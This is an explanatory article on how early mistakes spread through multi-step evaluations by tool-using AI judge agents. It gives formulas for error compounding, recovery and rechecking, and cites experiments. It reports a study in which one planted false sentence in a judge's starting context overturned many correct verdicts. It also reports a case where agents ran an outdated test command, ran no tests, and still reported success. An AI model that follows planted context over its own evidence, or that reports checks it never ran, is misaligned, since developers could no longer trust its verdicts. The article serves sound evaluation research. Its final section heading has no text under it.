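# How early errors spread through multi-step verification by AI judge agents

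## How an agent-style judge works and where its early mistakes enter

An agent-style judge is a language model that checks a piece of work in several steps and then gives a verdict on whether it is good enough. It uses tools, which are software functions that open a file, query a database or run a test. Developers use these judges mainly to evaluate the output of other AI agents, which is now too long and plentiful for people to grade by hand. A verdict can cover the whole piece of work or a single criterion. Developers use verdicts to compare AI systems and to select examples for training new ones, so a wrong verdict can do harm beyond the work being judged. Because the judge works in steps, it can make a mistake early and base later steps on it.

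### Reading a packet and gathering evidence

A simpler kind of AI judge receives a fixed packet (the task, the answer, perhaps a grading guide) and returns its verdict in a single step. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the work under evaluation, $C$ the context supplied with it, $J$ the judging model and $\hat{y}$ the verdict. If the work is a database migration and the packet holds just the log, this judge can assess only whether the log looks plausible, while an agent-style judge can open the database and count the rows.

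Tools usually help, though not for every model. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge on 155 tasks and found that tools raised two models' scores by about 13 points out of 100. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results on long recordings of computer use. When the judge could inspect the recording with tools, GPT-5.5's accuracy (averaged over good and bad work) rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, while that of the open model Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The comparison changed the whole harness, the software that runs a model's tools and manages its context, so tools alone may not explain either shift. Still, gathering evidence adds steps that a packet reader doesn't take, and the judge can make a mistake at any of them.

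You and colleagues describe those steps with four expressions:

- Action: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$
- Observation: $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$
- New state: $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$
- Verdict: $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$

The letter $t$ counts steps. The evaluation state $s_t$ is everything the judge carries into step $t$, including its context, notes, earlier verdicts and findings (intermediate results, such as what a file contains). The starting state $s_0$ holds the work and any instructions or remarks that came with it. The judge's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ based on the state. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", since the same model may choose differently on another run. $\Omega$ carries out the action and returns the observation $o_t$. The update $u$ incorporates the action and the observation into a new state. After the last step, $T$, the rule $g$ turns the final state into the verdict.

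Three of the four expressions take the state as an input, so a mistake in the state can affect what the judge looks at next, how it interprets the result and how it decides. $\Omega$ does not depend on the state, because a file has the same contents whatever the judge's notes contain. But this helps little if the judge opens the wrong file.

### A running example

Suppose a coding agent has to write a small program that learns to sort photographs. The program must have a data loader, the code that reads the photographs from disk; it must train a model on the loader's output; and it must save its results. Each requirement after the first depends on the one before it, an arrangement borrowed from the test set that *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced for the first system of that name. The coding agent has met all three requirements, but it has also left an old draft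 of the loader in a folder called "backup", and the loading function in that draft is still empty.

| Step | Judge's action | Observation | Finding recorded | Actual state of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "loader" and opens the first hit | The backup copy, with an empty function | Loader is an empty shell: not met | The current loader works |
| 2 | Searches the training script for placeholder data | A line that generates random images | Model trains on random images: not met | That line runs only in a quick self-test |
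| 3 | Opens the results file | An accuracy of 91% | Figure cannot come from real photographs: not met | The result is genuine |
| Verdict | | | Fail | Should be a pass |

The tool output at step 1 is accurate, including the file path. The judge makes the mistake when it updates its notes, recording a fact about the backup copy as a fact about the loader. This mistake then shapes the query at step 2. With a correct note, the judge would probably have run the training script or followed its link to the loader. Instead, it searches for a substitute data source and finds a line that fits. At step 3, a judge with a clean state would have opened the same file and seen the same number, but interpreted it differently.

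### Where the first mistake comes from

The example begins with a misread observation, in which the tool returns sound information and the judge draws a false finding from it. Shi and colleagues found this to be one of the most common failures of their judges. In one case they describe, the task was to repair a bug in a neural network, and the coding agent had changed something irrelevant. The judge read the whole file, spent most of its effort tracing the consequences of that change, and never checked the layer that contained the bug.

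A judge can reach a wrong intermediate verdict even when all its findings are correct. In another case from Shi and colleagues, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found all seven duplicate pairs and considered the strict reading of the instruction, which was correct, but accepted the work because the looser reading was "defensible". If a judge makes such a decision in the middle of an evaluation, later steps receive a verdict of "met" or "not met" without the doubts that preceded it.

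A judge can also make false assumptions about its environment that it never checks. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied one such assumption in coding agents. A project's instruction file gave a command for running the tests, but the developers had since moved the tests to another folder, so the command ran none. Agents often passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the system then reported success because the second program had succeeded. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own repair ran no tests. A judge that relied on the same success signal would record that the tests pass.

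An assumption can also be true at first and later become false. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a tool observation as stale when it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what the same source would return now. In its example, an agent reads that free shipping starts at 100, someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent then tells a customer with an order of 60 that shipping costs extra.

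Some false assumptions are present before the judge starts work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to the starting context of tool-using judges, saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges otherwise got right, depending on the judge and the dataset. The two Claude models seldom went wrong for lack of evidence. In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then followed the false sentence. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated but still judged the migration a failure.

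### How a mistake travels

Early mistakes spread most directly through the context, because the text of an old reading stays there. Liu and colleagues let agents read an altered document, immediately restored the original, and graded the agents' answers against it. Three models answered 20, 15 and 24 of 40 questions correctly, while each answered all 40 correctly when the document had not been altered. Warning them that the file had changed raised the counts only to 26, 23 and 31. These were question-answering agents in a test designed to expose such errors, so the rates are little guide to how often judges fail in ordinary use. But they show that an old reading can still affect a model's answers after a warning.

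Rereading may not be enough either. If the judge in the example later opened the current loader, its context would contain both versions. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes answer with an old value even when the new one is also in context. In open models, they could still recover the new value from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model had the information but failed to select it.

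Condensing a finding into a stored note can make a mistake harder to detect. The note "Loader is an empty shell" leaves out the path to the backup folder, which would have revealed the error. Retrieval can also favor a wrong note over a correct one. *STALE* (2026), a test of memory in AI assistants, includes a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin. When a question presupposed that the user still lived in Seattle, the memory system ranked the old Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and the answer opened with advice about Seattle. A judge that bases its next query on a wrong note faces much the same problem. Zhuge and colleagues dropped the memory component from their judge because earlier wrong judgments were misleading later ones.

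A mistake can also determine what the judge checks next, as in step 2 of the example. You et al. use the term "upstream lock-in" for designs in which one flawed early output constrains every later judgment. A mistake can also affect when the judge stops. Some of the judges that Brown et al. tested stopped at the first sign that agreed with the false note. More checking may not help, since reversals became more frequent in the two Claude judges as the number of turns rose. That correlation is weak (about 0.2), however, and hard cases may simply take more turns. In the two open models, reversals became less frequent as the number of turns rose.

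Finally, the rule that combines verdicts can spread an error even if the judge makes no further mistakes. Zhuge and colleagues score each requirement in two ways, first on its own and then counting it only if the requirements it depends on are also met. Their human graders' consensus was that GPT-Pilot, a coding system, met 44.8% of requirements on the first count and 29.0% on the second. In the running example, a wrong "not met" for the loader would make the training and the results count as not met under the second method, even if the judge checked both of those correctly.

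### Telling the errors apart

An error in the judged work is separate from an error in the judging, and telling them apart takes some independent knowledge of the truth. If the current loader really had been empty, the judge's trace (the record of its actions, tool outputs and messages) might have looked much the same, and the verdict would have been right. Lù and colleagues show a 115-step recording in which someone draws a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, then recolours and exports it as instructed. The wrong shape remains through every later step, which is an error spreading through the judged work, and a judge that overlooks it makes a second error, this time in the judging.

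A judge can reject good work (a false rejection) or accept bad work (a false acceptance). Claude Opus 4.7 did both in tests by Lù and colleagues. It rejected a correct recording for supposedly having a copied project in the wrong folder, and it accepted one in which a message went to a staff-wide channel instead of the correct one. Overall rates don't separate the two errors. GPT-5.5, the most accurate judge in those tests, wrongly rejected 28% of valid recordings and wrongly accepted 10% of invalid ones. In the file tasks of Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the opposite imbalance, with 9% false rejections and 49% false acceptances. A developer who uses verdicts to select training data would lose good examples with GPT-5.5 and let in bad ones with DeepSeek-V3.2.

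The effect of an early error's direction also depends on how the judge combines its verdicts. If every criterion must be met, one early false "not met" fails good work, but a false "met" passes bad work only if no other criterion catches the fault.

Propagation and compounding are also easy to confuse. Compounding means that errors become more likely overall as checks are added, even if no check affects another. With three independent checks that each have a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14.3%. Propagation means that an early error makes later steps more likely to be wrong. Suppose that any earlier error raises the chance of error at each later check from 5% to 60%. The chance of at least one error is still 14.3%, because the increase applies only after an error has occurred, but the chance of two or more errors rises from 0.7% to 7.1%.

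So when the work is good, this kind of propagation makes wrong verdicts about ten times as frequent under a majority rule, but doesn't change their frequency under a rule that every requirement must hold. Under either rule, it should also make the error harder to correct, because anyone who doubts the finding about the loader will see two further findings that agree with it.

A cluster of errors in a trace doesn't prove that one led to another, because a confusing project could cause each of them separately. A cleaner test is to plant a known error and compare the result with runs that lack it, as Brown and colleagues did with their false note.

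### Evidence from agents that do tasks

Much of the experimental evidence on early errors comes from agents that write code or answer questions. This evidence is relevant to judges because a coding agent goes through the same cycle of state, action, observation and update, often with the same model and harness. Lù and colleagues ran their judges inside Claude Code, Codex and similar coding programs. In two of the five datasets that Brown and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had produced the work it later judged. A model that handles its own earlier mistakes badly when it writes code would probably also do so when it grades code.

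The analogy between judges and task-doing agents is weaker when it comes to changing the environment. A judge mostly reads, and You and colleagues note that the external state "need not change during evaluation". A coding agent that mistakes the loader for an empty shell may overwrite it and destroy the original evidence. A judge that makes the same mistake leaves the loader intact, and reading the right file once could correct the error. Studies of task-doing agents may in this respect overstate how lasting a judge's errors are.

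They may also understate them, because task-doing agents often run into their own mistakes. The agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied generally worked around the outdated path within a few calls, since the repository contradicted the instruction, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. A judge that wrongly writes "not met" doesn't cause a crash, so its errors are probably less likely to be noticed, though easier to repair once someone looks.

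Some judges also change the environment they are checking. If the judge in the example had run the training script to check the second requirement, the script would have written a new results file. The third requirement would then have appeared to be met even if the coding agent had never saved anything.

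## Mathematical models of error growth with pipeline length

The simplest model of how an evaluation's length affects its reliability treats each step as an independent chance of error. More realistic models add links between errors, recovery from them, and the rule that turns findings into a verdict, each of which can change the estimate a lot. Most of these models come from research on agents that do tasks, or from machine learning in general. Their algebra also applies to judges, but their error rates may not, so the numbers below are illustrations unless a source measured them.

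### Independent steps

If a judge takes $N$ steps and gets each one right with probability $p$, regardless of the others, then

$$\Pr(\text{all } N \text{ steps right}) = p^N.$$

A process with 99% accuracy per step is more likely than not to contain an error once it reaches 69 steps (Wang, Wen et al., 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the length $H$ at which the chance of success falls to a target $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

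$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The table shows the largest whole number of steps that still meets each target.

| Accuracy per step | 50% chance of no error | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 steps | 2 steps | none |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |

Small gains in per-step accuracy matter most when accuracy is already high. Going from 99% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps to the number a judge can run with a 50% chance of making no errors, while going from 90% to 90.1% adds less than a tenth of a step. If the required chance of an error-free run rises from 50% to 90%, a judge that could run for 68 steps can run for only 10.

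Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time, measuring a task's length by how long a human would need to complete it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves each time the task length grows by a fixed amount. The task length it can manage at 80% success is then about a third of the length it can manage at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

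The formula $p^N$ depends on four assumptions:

- Every step has the same accuracy.
- An error at one step doesn't affect the chance of error at another.
- The judge never corrects an error.
- Every step is necessary, so one error is enough to spoil the result.

None of these is safe for an agent-style judge.

### Unequal steps and linked errors

The first assumption, that every step is equally accurate, is easy to drop. If step $i$ has accuracy $p_i$, the chance that all steps are right is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N$, and one weak step can lower it more than all the others combined. With nine steps at 99% and one at 70%, the chance is 64%. Making the other nine perfect would raise it only to 70%. A judge that opens files reliably but often misreads ambiguous instructions would gain little from better file handling.

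Dropping the independence assumption has a larger effect, and it can raise or lower the chance that every check is right. If three checks are each 95% accurate and independent, the chance that all three are right is 85.7%. If the checks always fail together, perhaps because the judge has opened the wrong project, the chance rises to 95%. If no two ever fail in the same run, it falls to 85%. With 20 such checks, it can be anywhere from zero to 95%. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of a long evaluation unless one also knows how the errors are linked.

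Wang and colleagues give a more general formula based on the hazard, which is the chance that failure first occurs at a given step when it has not occurred before:

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-\lambda_t).$$

$S_N$ is the chance of getting through $N$ steps without failure, and $\lambda_t$ is the hazard at step $t$. If the hazard stays at 1%, the chance of getting through 20 steps is 82%. If it starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step, the chance is 67%.

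If "failure" means the first wrong finding, the hazard excludes everything after it. This is why propagation in the earlier example, where one error raised the chance of later errors from 5% to 60%, did not change the chance of a flawless record. The hazard can still rise for reasons other than propagation, such as a context that grows longer and harder to use.

A plot of success against length can give a misleading hazard when projects differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all projects are easy to judge, with a 1% chance of error per step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Across all projects, the hazard falls from 5.5% at step 1 to about 2.3% at step 20, even though the judges do not become more careful. It falls because most evaluations of hard projects have already failed by step 20, and most of those still free of error concern easy projects.

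This problem is behind a recent disagreement about agents that do tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The fitted curve for every model implied a falling hazard. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves of this shape can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

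Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If a task has a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per minute, one run of length $t$ succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Two independent runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, the same as a single run of length $2t$. The two probabilities remain equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the failure rate rises during a task, the single run with the same chance of success as the pair is shorter than $2t$. If the rate falls, that run is longer than $2t$. Zhao found some evidence in METR's data that the rate rises and none that it falls, under assumptions the data can't verify. Developers could repeat a judge's evaluations in the same way to test whether it deteriorates during long ones.

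Measured success can also fall below the independent-step prediction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that one model performing long tasks succeeded 22.2% of the time, while the formula predicted 33.0%. In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call independent compounding a useful null model rather than an established law. That seems right, since the formula is a good baseline for detecting departures from independence but does not reliably predict how a particular judge will perform.

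### Recovery

The third assumption, that errors are never corrected, matters most for long evaluations. Wang and colleagues relax it with a model of three states. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that it could still correct) or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$, fails for good with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated. Let $C_n$ and $X_n$ be the chances that the run is clean or contaminated after $n$ steps, starting from $C_0 = 1$ and $X_0 = 0$. Then

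$$C_{n+1} = (1-q)\,C_n + r\,X_n, \qquad X_{n+1} = q\,C_n + (1-r-b)\,X_n.$$

The remainder, $1 - C_n - X_n$, is the chance that the run has failed. The first and last rows of the table use Wang and colleagues' illustrative rates, and the middle rows change one rate at a time.

| Rates per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ = 3%, $b$ = 5%, $r$ = 0 | 11% | 5% |
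| Half the error rate: $q$ = 1.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Half the failure rate: $b$ = 2.5% | 24% | 5% |
| Some recovery: $r$ = 25% | 64% | 58% |

Recovery has so much influence because a contaminated run can recover before it fails. The chance that it fails before recovering is $b/(r+b)$. With no recovery this is 1, so every error is eventually fatal. With $r$ at 25% and $b$ at 5% it is one in six. Without recovery, the error rate would have to fall about sixfold, from 3% to 0.5%, to give similar survival (67%). Reducing a judge's error rate that much may well be harder than getting it to notice and fix a quarter of its standing errors at each step, which may itself be hard.

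Because a judge seldom destroys the evidence that could correct it, $b$ may be close to zero until it gives the verdict. With $b = 0$, the chance that the evaluation state is clean settles at

$$\frac{r}{q+r}.$$

With $q$ at 3%, the chance of a clean state eventually levels off at 89% if $r$ is 25% and at 62.5% if $r$ is 5%. With no recovery, it keeps falling towards zero. So longer evaluations need not become steadily less reliable, provided the judge keeps correcting itself at a constant rate until the end.

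That proviso is a strong one, because the model treats a contaminated run the same way whether the error is one step old or thirty. In the running example, two more false findings supported the false finding about the loader, which probably made it harder to abandon. If $r$ falls as an error ages, the constant-rate model is too optimistic. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) offers a way to check. It fits a similar chain of states to agents' traces, then tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. If it does, the simple chain is inadequate. In seven controlled simulations, the fitted chains predicted success at each length to within about 5 percentage points, but the paper leaves traces from real coding benchmarks to future work.

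The scoring method can distort estimates of $r$. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of tool calls in which each output fed the next call, and scored every call against one fixed correct sequence. None of the 580 steps after an error returned to that sequence. But the later correct values depended on numbers hidden inside the tools, so a model that had left the sequence could not work them out. The score therefore could not distinguish a model that often corrected itself from one that never did. When the researchers instead checked whether each call followed correctly from the value the model held, most of the apparent effect of earlier errors disappeared. In two models, an earlier error reduced the accuracy of later calls by about 15% and 32%, instead of 100%.

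Developers can easily make the same mistake with judges. If they compare a judge's actions with one reference trace, a judge that opens the backup loader and later finds the current one may never count as recovered. Comparing the judge's findings with the actual state of the work avoids this.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar states

The models so far treat an error as either present or absent. A separate line of theory, from imitation learning, counts how many further mistakes an error can cause. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's decisions in situations the expert reached. Once the program makes a mistake, it may enter situations the expert never met, where its training is of little help.

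Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the learner's expected total cost, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in situations the expert would reach. Each step costs between 0 and 1.

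*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive explanation. The first error occurs at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. If the learner never recovers, it gets that step and all the remaining ones wrong, $T-t+1$ in total. A longer task has more chances for a first error and more steps that can go wrong after it. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the expected number of wrong steps is as follows.

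| Steps | Independent errors | Lost after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

Doubling the length doubles the first count and nearly quadruples the second. This quadratic growth is a worst case, and it must eventually slow because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the number of steps. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, $J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$, in which $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to length. With $u = 3$ and the same 1% error rate, the bound for 40 steps is 1.2 wrong steps.

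Ross and colleagues first applied this work to programs that steered a car in a racing game and played a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, so its relevance to judges is indirect. Still, it gives a reason to distrust a common kind of test, in which a developer gives a judge correct notes and asks it to check the next requirement. A judge that is right 99% of the time on this test has a 1% error rate in the expert's situations. The theory allows its accuracy to be far worse when its notes already contain a false finding.

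The quadratic result concerns the number of wrong steps, but users of a judge usually care about the verdict. The effect of the extra wrong steps on the verdict depends on how the judge combines its findings.

### How the combining rule changes the result

The fourth assumption was that every step is necessary. A judge comes closest to meeting this assumption when work passes only if every criterion is met. If the work is good and each check independently has a 5% chance of wrongly returning "not met", the chance of wrongly rejecting the work is 14% with three criteria and 64% with 20.

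Under the same rule, however, longer checklists make the judge more accurate on bad work. If just one criterion is unmet, the judge wrongly accepts the work only if it misses that fault and doesn't falsely mark any other criterion "not met". Assuming that it also misses a real fault 5% of the time, this happens in 4.5% of cases with three criteria and in 1.9% with 20. The longer checklist catches more bad work partly by accident, because a false "not met" on another criterion produces the right verdict for the wrong reason.

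Under a majority rule, the work passes if more than half of its criteria are met. With nine criteria and independent 5% errors, a judge wrongly fails fully correct work in about 0.003% of cases, compared with 37% if every criterion must be met. This low rate depends heavily on the errors being independent. If any earlier error raises the chance of error at each later check to 60%, as in the earlier example, the majority rule wrongly fails correct work in about 12% of cases.

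Passing a program that meets a majority of the criteria is also a different standard from requiring it to meet all of them. In the running example, a program with a broken data loader would pass if it met the other two requirements, which few developers would want. Judges could keep the original standard by taking several votes on each requirement and still requiring the program to meet every one. Those votes also need to be independent, and three votes based on the same misleading file are not independent.

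A dependency graph can also enlarge an error. The stricter of Zhuge and colleagues' two scores counts a requirement only if those it depends on are also met. In the running example, a false "not met" for the loader therefore removes credit for all three requirements, while the same mistake about the results removes credit for only one.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false "not met", fully correct work receives on average 95% of its credit when the requirements don't depend on each other. When each requirement depends on the one before it, the work receives 90% with three requirements and 76% with ten. The arithmetic is the same as for the learner that cannot recover from its first error, because a first error at position $k$ of $N$ removes credit for $N-k+1$ requirements.

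The graph's shape matters as well as its size. If nine requirements all depend directly on the loader and not on one another, the average credit is about 91%, because only a mistake about the loader can cancel credit for other requirements. Something similar seems to hold for groups of agents that do tasks. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty messages between agents in which a flat arrangement, where the evidence had another route, kept 53% task success, while sequential and hierarchical arrangements kept about 3%.

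Dependency scoring can also change a verdict only from "met" to "not met." A false "met" for the loader therefore removes a safeguard without changing the verdicts on requirements that depend on it. For these reasons, a judge that scores this way should check a requirement more carefully when many others depend on it, especially if the verdict is "not met."

### The effect of one recheck

A recheck can correct a wrong finding, but it can also spoil a right one. The following calculation is an original illustration with assumed rates, not a published measurement. It needs five quantities:

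- $e$, the chance that the original finding is wrong
- $d$, the chance that the recheck detects an error when there is one
- $c$, the chance that the judge then corrects it successfully
- $f$, the chance of a false alarm when the finding is right
- $h$, the chance that a false alarm leads the judge to replace the right finding with a wrong one

A wrong finding stays wrong unless the judge both detects and corrects it, which contributes $e(1-dc)$. A right finding becomes wrong if there is a false alarm and the judge acts on it, which contributes $(1-e)fh$. The new error rate is the sum:

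$$e' = e(1-dc) + (1-e)fh.$$

If $d = 0.6$, $c = 0.8$, $f = 0.05$ and $h = 0.3$, a recheck corrects 48% of errors and turns 1.5% of correct findings into errors. It lowers an original error rate of 5% to about 4.0%, but raises a rate of 1% to about 2.0%. The recheck makes a strong judge less accurate because such a judge has few errors to correct and many correct findings to spoil.

The break-even point is where repairs and damage balance. Setting $e' = e$ gives $e\,dc = (1-e)fh$, and therefore

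$$e^* = \frac{fh}{dc+fh},$$

or about 3% with these rates.

The effect builds up when a judge rechecks every finding. In an evaluation with 20 independent findings, this recheck raises the chance that all are right from 36% to 44% if the original error rate is 5%, but lowers it from 82% to 67% if the original rate is 1%.

Rechecking again doesn't get around the limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived a formula of the same form for models that answer a question repeatedly, seeing only their previous answer. In their notation a model keeps a right answer with probability $CL$ and fixes a wrong one with probability $CS$, which here correspond to $1-fh$ and $dc$. Their accuracy after $t$ rounds is

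$$\mathrm{Acc}_t = \mathrm{Upp} - \alpha^t(\mathrm{Upp} - \mathrm{Acc}_0), \qquad \mathrm{Upp} = \frac{CS}{1-CL+CS}, \qquad \alpha = CL - CS.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy before any correction, and $\mathrm{Upp}$ is the accuracy that repeated correction approaches. Substituting the recheck rates gives a limiting error, $1-\mathrm{Upp}$, of $e^*$. After three rounds, an initial error rate of 5% falls to about 3.3% and one of 1% rises to about 2.8%, and both approach 3% with further rounds. The error rate can approach zero only if the checker never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues found that the curve fitted five rounds of self-correction well across eight models and eight datasets, mostly of short-answer questions. They did not test judges that use tools.

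The formula suggests two ways to make rechecks more useful. One is to recheck only findings with an error rate above the break-even point, such as those based on a single search hit. The other is to make false alarms less harmful, for example by requiring the judge to produce new evidence before it can overturn a finding. If this lowers $h$ from 0.3 to 0.05, the break-even point falls from 3% to about 0.5%. The requirement may also block some valid corrections, which would lower $c$ and offset part of the gain.

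A larger difficulty is that $d$ depends on why the finding was wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that checkers often share information with the work they check, so whatever caused the first error may also cause the recheck to miss it. In the running example, a recheck that searched for "loader" again and opened the first hit would find the same empty function in the backup folder and confirm the mistake. A recheck that read only the judge's note would have even less to go on. One that started from the training script and followed its link to the loader would reach the right file. $d$ also depends on the kind of error. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which task-doing agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible.

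Shared causes of error can cancel the benefit of a recheck. Suppose half of a judge's errors have causes that also affect the recheck, which detects only 10% of those errors but still detects 60% of the rest. The overall value of $d$ falls to 0.35. With the other rates unchanged, the break-even point rises to about 5.1%, so a recheck that used to lower a 5% error rate to 4% now raises it slightly. A developer who had measured $d$ on randomly chosen planted errors, few of which have causes that also affect the recheck, would wrongly expect the recheck to lower the error rate.

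## Experiments on longer chains of steps

The independent-step model predicts that accuracy per step stays the same however long a run gets, and that the success rate of a chain equals the product of the success rates of its parts. Experiments on models that do tasks contradict both predictions. Individual steps become less accurate as a run goes on, but whole chains can succeed far more often than the product suggests. The evidence on judges is weaker, because longer cases also tend to be harder.

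### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only how well a model carries out a plan, so they supplied the plan and all the knowledge it needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Every turn then named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result:

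$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t].$$

Here $S_t$ is the total after turn $t$, $k_t$ is the word for that turn and $D[k_t]$ is its number.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model updates its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If the true total is 40 but the model has reported 50, and the next number is 7, answering 57 counts as a correct turn.

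The experiments tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have produced the same drop in task accuracy.

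Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs of lookups alone or additions alone. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Models seem to have difficulty maintaining a state while doing something else, which an agent-style judge also has to do.

### Old errors and long contexts

Turn accuracy could fall because a longer context is harder to use, or because a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, which is called self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Only the error rate differed between these histories, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors. If accuracy fell below its starting level even with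 an error-free history, the cause was the length of the context.

With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, but larger models lost less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507) were nearly perfect. Even these models became steadily less accurate as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

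Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell so quickly. Like the propagation described earlier, self-conditioning starts only after a first error, and task accuracy counts only error-free runs as correct.

Thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before each answer, gave a different result. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even all of them. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect, though that test is harder to interpret because the researchers also had to invent the reasoning in the histories.

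Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Thinking models learn partly from rewards for correct answers, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. Their earlier reasoning is also removed from the context, so they may approach each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to previous answers.

This second reason may not apply to judges. To decide whether a model was trained on real photographs, a judge will normally rely on its earlier finding about the data loader, unless it opens the loader again. A thinking judge may avoid copying a pattern of mistakes and still reach a wrong conclusion by reasoning correctly from a false finding.

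### Two attempted remedies

Sinha and colleagues first tried a prompt that told the model to check its last total before each new turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole history. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, because they often made mistakes in the recalculation.

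A sliding window, which kept only the most recent turns in context, worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer as the window shrank. The method suits a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. A judge's latest notes, however, may leave out details it needs later, like the file path in the loader example.

*LEAD* (2026) similarly found that, on long puzzles, isolating each step improved reliability more than shortening the context did. But complete isolation removes the information a model needs to detect an earlier mistake, so the method in *LEAD* checks a few steps ahead and keeps some nearby context.

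Dividing the same work into fewer, larger turns had no consistent effect in the running-total task. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma3 12B did best with either very small or very large ones. The model probably also determines whether a judge should check one criterion per turn or several.

### What newer work adds

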